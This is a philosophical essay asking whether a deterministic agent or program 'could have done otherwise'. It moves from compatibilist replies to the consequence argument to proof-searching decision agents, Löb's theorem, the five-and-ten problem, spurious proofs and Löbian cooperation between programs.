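Most compatibilists who want to keep leeway deny step 4 or step 6. They hold that an agent can do otherwise even though, if she had, the past or the laws would have been different. (Others attack Beta, which van Inwagen revised after Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample.) Cyr and Gilley think that denying either step has a drawback, since most of us feel that the actual past and laws limit what we can do. They complain that List denies one without admitting it. If we hold the whole physical past and the laws fixed, the woman is in state *p* and will drink tea. Coffee seems possible only if we forget that she is in *p*.

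They compare her to someone playing a video game. It seems to the player that she can reach either of two positions. But the present position results from one string of code, which leads to only one of those two. A different string would have looked the same on the screen and led to the other. Cyr and Gilley say that if the player found this out, she would be right to conclude that she had no real alternative.

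List objects that the consequence argument makes a category mistake by applying the notion of having a choice, which concerns agents, to propositions about physics. This objection is weak because, as Cyr and Gilley point out, it makes sense to ask whether anyone has a choice about there being an electron in a particle collider, and someone who can press the right button may well have one. A defender of List could accuse them of begging the question by bringing physics back in. They answer that List himself says an agent's physical state settles her psychological state, so he can't treat the physics as irrelevant.

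Sekatskaya and Gebharter agree that the original position is inconsistent, but they think List can keep most of it if he openly becomes a compatibilist of the familiar kind. They propose replacing the fixity of the whole past with Supervenient Fixity, which holds fixed the laws of nature and the agent's *psychological* past but lets the underlying physical states vary. The woman could then have had coffee, because she would have had it if her wondering had taken the form of physical state *q*. They also require that the act result from her intention in the normal way. If a third physical state had made her hand seize a glass of vodka she was not considering, she would not have done that freely.

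They admit that nothing in the woman's psychological past settles which of the two drinks she chooses, and they quote Robert Kane, who believes in undetermined free will, as calling this lack of control "the price to pay for freedom". That seems a lot to accept in a deterministic world. Consider a language model that picks its next word with a pseudorandom number. If we leave the number out of our description, the model has several possible continuations, whereas a model that always picks the most probable word has just one. It would be strange if the number made the first model better able to choose. People who want to have been able to do otherwise usually want their act to have depended on their reasons, which the older conditional accounts were trying to capture.

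Cyr and Gilley would accept a new, principled reason to deny that the past or the laws are fixed, but they have not found one. The chess programmer has a good reason not to hold everything fixed, since she wants to know what to repair. But van Inwagen can accept her reason without granting that the losing program had any real alternative in that game, because her reason concerns what she wants to find out.

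### Which of these does a deliberator need?

"The program could have moved to the middle right" may therefore mean any of the following:

| Meaning | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| The move was possible given the exact past and the laws. | No, if determinism is true |
| An X would have appeared there if the program had sent that output. | Yes |
| The program would have sent that output if the square had had the highest score. | Yes |
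| It does move there in some runs from slightly different states. | Only if the position may vary |
| Its history as an agent, leaving out the physics, could have continued that way. | No, unless we count malfunctions |
| Before it scored the squares, nothing it had computed ruled the move out. | Yes |

Deliberation-incompatibilists think a deliberator must believe, or at least not disbelieve, that her options are possible given the exact past and the laws. The three meanings that are true of the program are enough for compatibilists. Pereboom's efficacy condition combines two of them. For an agent to do what she judges best, her judgement must control what she tries to do, and her attempts must affect the world. A program whose code ignored the scores would fail the first requirement, and the program with the short robot arm fails the second. The last meaning in the table is the closest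 the program comes to epistemic openness.

Lehrer's example of the sweets refutes the conditional as a definition of "can", because the man would take a red sweet if he chose one, yet his aversion makes him unable to choose one. But the example doesn't show that a deliberator needs to believe anything more. If the man knew of his aversion, he would be certain that he wasn't going to take a red sweet. The option would then not be epistemically open to him, and he would leave it out of his deliberation, as Nadia leaves out chocolate. If he didn't know of the aversion, he could sensibly wonder whether to take a red sweet, and he would find out about the aversion when he tried to choose one.

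The results of reruns from nearby states matter mostly to other people, or to the agent afterwards. A chess player deciding whether to castle needs to know whether her king has already moved, because the rules would then forbid castling, and what her opponent could do next. How often she castles in similar positions is useful to an opponent preparing to play her, and to her coach when they review the game.

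## What happens when a program can prove what it will do?

A determinist who has not yet chosen a shirt cannot deduce which one she will wear, because she does not know the exact past or all the laws of nature. A program may have all the premises it needs to deduce its output. If it can read its own code and input, the output follows from them by calculation.

The program's other outputs are also impossible in a stronger sense than her wearing the other shirt. We can describe a world with a slightly different past, in which she wears that shirt, without contradicting ourselves. But a given piece of code, correctly run on a given input, returns the same output whatever the past and the laws of physics. "If this code had returned 6 instead of 5" therefore begins a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible, just as "if 7 + 5 had been 13" does.

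Lewis's theory evaluates a counterfactual by considering possible situations in which its "if" part is true. A counterpossible has no such situations, so the theory counts every counterpossible as trivially true. "If this code had returned 6, we would have won" and "if this code had returned 6, we would have lost" are then both true, so nobody can use them to compare acts. Other philosophers allow impossible situations, as Williamson and Sandgren do for the scientist's bet. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) adds to the literature on counterpossibles.

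The noughts and crosses program avoids the difficulty because it reasons only about the board. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an imaginary agent in the same position, Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to change. Her actions are facts about that world, so she may be able to deduce them.

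Designers have a reason to study programs like Emmy, because a program's environment may contain copies of it or a predictor that has read its code, as in Newcomb's problem. To take account of them, the program has to reason about what its own code does.

### An agent that searches for proofs

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in a 2010 forum post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The world is a program, `world()`, which runs the agent's program, `agent()`, and returns a payoff. The agent can read the code of both.

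```
agent():
    look through all proofs up to a certain length for sentences of the form
        "if agent() = a, then world() = u"
    return the act a from the proven sentence with the highest u
```

In Newcomb's problem, `world()` runs `agent()` twice, first to determine whether the closed box is filled and then to determine which boxes the agent takes. The agent can prove from the code of `world()` that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. It therefore takes one box, as evidential decision theorists recommend.

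The "if" part of the sentence about taking both boxes is impossible, since the code returns "one box". But the agent acts on the sentence with the highest payoff, which makes that sentence's "if" part true, so it gets the million it proved it would get. Slepnev concludes that a deterministic program can have "a workable concept of 'could'", even with perfect knowledge of its own code.

A simpler program could replace every mention of `agent()` in the world's code with a fixed act and compute the outcome. This would work for the version of Newcomb's problem above. But if the predictor used a differently written program that always gave the same answer as the agent, the replacement would leave that program unchanged. An agent that searches for proofs could discover that the two programs are equivalent.

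In the comments on the post, one reader objects that the argument guarantees the truth only of the sentence about the act the agent chooses. Suppose act 1 would yield 1,000 and act 2 would yield 5, but the agent relies on an adviser who says that act 1 would yield 1 and act 2 would yield 5. The agent does act 2 and gets 5. Both of the adviser's claims are then true as logicians use "if", because a conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and the rest is false. The claim about act 1 is true simply because the agent did not do act 1. Relying on true conditionals, even proven ones, can therefore lead an agent to a bad choice.

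### Taking the five dollars

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it gets whichever it takes. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how a proof-searching agent can get this wrong. ("UDT" is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should consider what would follow if its algorithm always behaved in a certain way.)

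For each act, Benson-Tilsen's agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove the act would yield. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff. The agent also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals at once whether a sentence has a proof, whereas Slepnev's agent can only search proofs up to a certain length.

Suppose the agent tries the payoff 5 first for the $5 note, and the payoff 0 first for the $10 note. Because the agent can read its own code, it can take this order into account:

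1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent will not take the $10.
2. Then there is also a proof of "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
3. The agent tries 0 first for the $10 note, so it records 0.
4. It records 5 for the $5 note, which it can prove from the world's code.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5. So it does not take the $10.

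These steps show only that the agent won't take the $10 if there is a proof that it won't. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that there is such a proof.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to reason about programs and proofs. It says that if such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some sentence S, it can prove S. An essay in the journal Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, then "if S has a proof, then S is true" holds for every sentence S, yet the system can prove this only for sentences it can already prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that applying the theorem to a contradiction gives Gödel's result that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

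The agent can carry out steps 1 to 5 in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that it will not take the $10. It then records 0 for the $10 note and takes the $5.

None of the proofs contains a mistake. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is true because the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 because it has proved this sentence. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The sensible sentence, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 10", is also true, and the agent could have proved it. If it had tried a payoff of 10 first for the $10 note, it would have recorded 10 and taken that note. Its choice therefore depends on the order in which it tries the payoffs, which has nothing to do with what the notes are worth.

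In another version, from Demski and Garrabrant, the agent takes the $10 unless it proves that the $5 is better. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, so a longer search leads to a worse choice. An agent that acted on the shortest proofs would do better, since the proofs of what each note is worth are short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2012) describes a case where this fails. If the world performs a long calculation before paying for the better act, the natural proof becomes longer, while the spurious proof can ignore the calculation and stay about the same length.

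People don't seem to make this mistake. According to Demski and Garrabrant, someone who knows that she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still sees that taking it would leave her with less. They infer that human decision-making does something we do not yet understand. Part of the explanation may simply be that when she asks what she would get by taking the $5, she keeps in mind what the notes are worth and sets aside her prediction about herself. It is harder to say what she should set aside when someone else has based a decision on that prediction.

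### Would a little doubt help?

Compatibilists like Pereboom require only that a deliberator not be certain what she will do. A program might meet this requirement if its designer made it account for possible hardware faults, so that it was never quite certain of its output.

Some doubt about what it will do does solve a technical problem for an agent that uses probabilities. Such an agent can calculate the chance of a payoff, given an act, by dividing the probability that both occur by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it won't do the act, this gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, but a little doubt makes the result a definite number.

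An agent can regard an option as open and still misjudge it because of what it believes about itself. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of an agent that nearly always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects that a damaged agent would do many other foolish things too, so it thinks going right would be disastrous. Both paths are epistemically open to the agent, because it is not certain which it will take, but if this is its reason for always going left, it has made a mistake.

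A designer could instead make the agent occasionally act at random, at times the agent can't predict, so that it learns what each act leads to. But an act may have different results when nobody expects it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a security guard whose employer can read his code. If he stole on a rare random impulse, he might suffer little for it because the employer could not have predicted the theft, but if he made a policy of stealing, the employer would never have hired him.

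*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a related problem for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI normally treats its surroundings as separate from itself. The paper considers versions that try to predict their own actions by the same rules they use to predict their observations. Useful guarantees about the actions such an agent will take are hard to establish, so the paper analyses the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen them.

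### The rule against proving one's own inaction

The usual repair is a rule that Vladimir Nesov devised. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev puts it at the start of the agent's program:

1. If there is a proof that the agent will not do some act, it does that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, it finds a payoff that it can prove the act would bring.
3. It does the act with the highest payoff.

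The first step looks reckless, since an agent that proved it would not jump off a cliff would then jump. But if the axioms are sound, the agent never finds such a proof. Suppose it proved that it would not take the $10. By the first step it would take the $10, so the axioms would have proved a falsehood, which sound axioms cannot do. (If it also proved that it would not take the $5, it might take that note instead, but this too would falsify something it had proved.)

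The rule also prevents spurious proofs. The agent can prove from the world's code that taking the $10 pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays 0, it could prove that it won't take the $10, which we have just seen it can't do. It therefore finds only the payoffs 5 and 10, and takes the $10. Löb's theorem no longer produces a spurious proof, because if the agent could prove that it won't take the $10, it would take the $10.

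Slepnev's agent of 2010 had a similar protection without an explicit rule. If it had proved that it would not do some act, it could also have proved that the act would pay a trillion dollars, and that payoff would have led it to do the act. Benson-Tilsen proves that something like this is unavoidable for his kind of agent. To guarantee the best available act whatever the true payoffs are, the agent must try the highest possible payoff first for every act.

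One can often prove what a particular program will do, and Benson-Tilsen's agent proves this about itself. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, a forum post its author no longer endorses, argues that no decision algorithm can in general know its choice in advance, because a program could always consult the prediction and then do something else. It suggests that "could" expresses this ignorance. But as a comment on the post points out, the argument only limits methods that would have to work for *every* program. It doesn't show that a particular program can't predict itself without a special rule. Nesov's rule does prevent this, because a program that follows it really would defy the prediction.

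Benson-Tilsen finds the repair unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He also doubts whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. In one framework, an agent that immediately did any act it gave probability 0 might end up giving such acts infinitely small probabilities instead. And the rule is safe only if the axioms are sound and the proof checker works. If an error in the checker let through a false proof that the agent won't do something terrible, the agent would do it.

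### Comparison with Pereboom's condition

Under clause (b) of Pereboom's condition, the woman with the file about her brain could still deliberate about choosing the white shirt, because she had not deduced that the file ruled it out and so did not believe that it did.

A real program that follows Nesov's rule is in much the same position, if we treat what it has proved as its beliefs. It has no oracle, so it can check proofs only up to some length. A complete record of its run would prove that it does not take the $5, but that record includes the whole search and is longer than any proof the program checks. Taking the $5 is therefore inconsistent with the code and the axioms, but the program has not derived the inconsistency.

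The agent with the oracle is different, because no proof of *any* length from its axioms shows that it won't take the $5. Taking the $5 is therefore consistent with the axioms, in that assuming it leads to no derivable contradiction, which is closer to clause (a). But it is still mathematically impossible. Someone who assumes that the axioms are sound can work out that the agent takes the $10, but the agent can't prove from its axioms that they are sound. So whether clause (a) applies depends on whether "consistent" means free of derivable contradictions or really possible.

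The woman's option also stays open only by luck, since a friend might finish the derivation and show it to her. The agent with the oracle does not face this risk, because no proof from its own axioms shows that it will not take the $5. Nesov's rule ensures that the agent lacks the belief that a deliberator under Pereboom's clause only happens to lack.

People don't need to defy their own predictions this way. Nadia believes she won't choose chocolate and leaves it out of her deliberation, which does no harm because she has already considered how it tastes and what it does to her skin. The five-and-ten agent excludes the $10 without comparing what the notes are worth. Ruling out an option because you predict you won't choose it is a problem when the prediction replaces a comparison of the options instead of being based on one.

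The example gives compatibilists some support. The agent can prove that its code returns exactly one of the two acts, but it can't rule out either one by proof. Kapitan said that determinists likewise believe that one option is closed without believing this of any particular option. The agent's axioms are consistent, so an agent can have these attitudes without contradiction even when it has its complete code. Van Inwagen could reply that the agent does not believe that it can take either note, and the mathematics does not show whether deliberation requires that belief.

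### Two attempts to formalise counterpossibles

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) look for a general account of what would happen if an algorithm returned a different output from the one it actually returns. Like Demski and Garrabrant, they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley.

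Soares and Fallenstein's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal decision theorist treats the other program's act as independent of her own. If *p* is the probability that the other cooperates, cooperating scores 2*p* and defecting scores 2*p* + 1, so she defects whatever *p* is. But identical programs cannot act differently. If we suppose instead that their shared algorithm returns "cooperate", each gets 2, and if it returns "defect", each gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein think the program should cooperate for this reason, although they acknowledge that many decision theorists disagree.

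Soares and Fallenstein's first approach uses a diagram in which arrows show what depends on what. A causal diagram would have a separate point for each program's act. They add a point for the algorithm, with arrows to both acts. To evaluate cooperating, the agent sets the algorithm's point to "cooperate" and follows the arrows to the payoff.

The approach fails because nobody has a general method for drawing the diagram or for working out what a change in it would affect. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm rewritten in another programming language, and represent an opponent that copies it 80 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Even with a complete diagram, it would need to know which other mathematical facts change along with its output, such as whether another program's rough model of the agent would also have given a different answer. The causal version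 of this question has an answer because physical causes lead to their effects, but mathematical facts do not cause one another.

The second approach replaces the diagram with a search for proofs. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst, trying every act for each one. It returns the first act for which it can prove "if the algorithm returns this act, this outcome follows". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it finds no proof that either act leads to a payoff of 3. It then proves that cooperating leads to a payoff of 2, and returns "cooperate".

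The procedure works when an agent applies it to itself, because it tries the best outcome first, which gives it the protection Benson-Tilsen described. But it can fail when an agent applies it to other programs. Suppose a program always returns Low, for a payoff of 1, though Medium would have brought 2 and High 3. We can prove that the program does not return Medium, so we can also prove "if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3". If the procedure tries Medium before High, it wrongly identifies Medium as the program's best act. Slepnev had already conceded that his agent could reason about its own alternatives but would "fail miserably" at reasoning about another agent's.

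Proof search explains what a program "could" do only from the program's own point of view, which is a serious limitation. It doesn't help a chess programmer who asks what the losing program could have done, because she is asking about someone else's alternatives. Proof search also needs an oracle, and it gives the program nothing to act on if the world involves chance or if the axioms are too weak to prove what an act would lead to. Soares and Fallenstein say it is not clear that a satisfactory general method exists.

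### When a self-fulfilling proof helps

Researchers have had more success with programs that use Löb's theorem to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses DupocBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. The programs can prove that if there is a short enough proof that they both cooperate, then they do. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists, so both programs find it.

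*Math for AI safety* points out that programs can cooperate in this way without being copies of each other and without letting a defector exploit them. Other researchers have checked such results in Lean 4, a language for computer-verified proofs, and have automated writing proofs that pairs of programs cooperate.

Like the five-and-ten agent, DupocBot makes a sentence true by acting on a proof of it, but the result is good. Its programmer has already decided that it should cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with it, so it doesn't have to evaluate a counterpossible about what would happen if it defected. The five-and-ten agent has to compare its options itself, so it must work out what would follow from the act it does not do.
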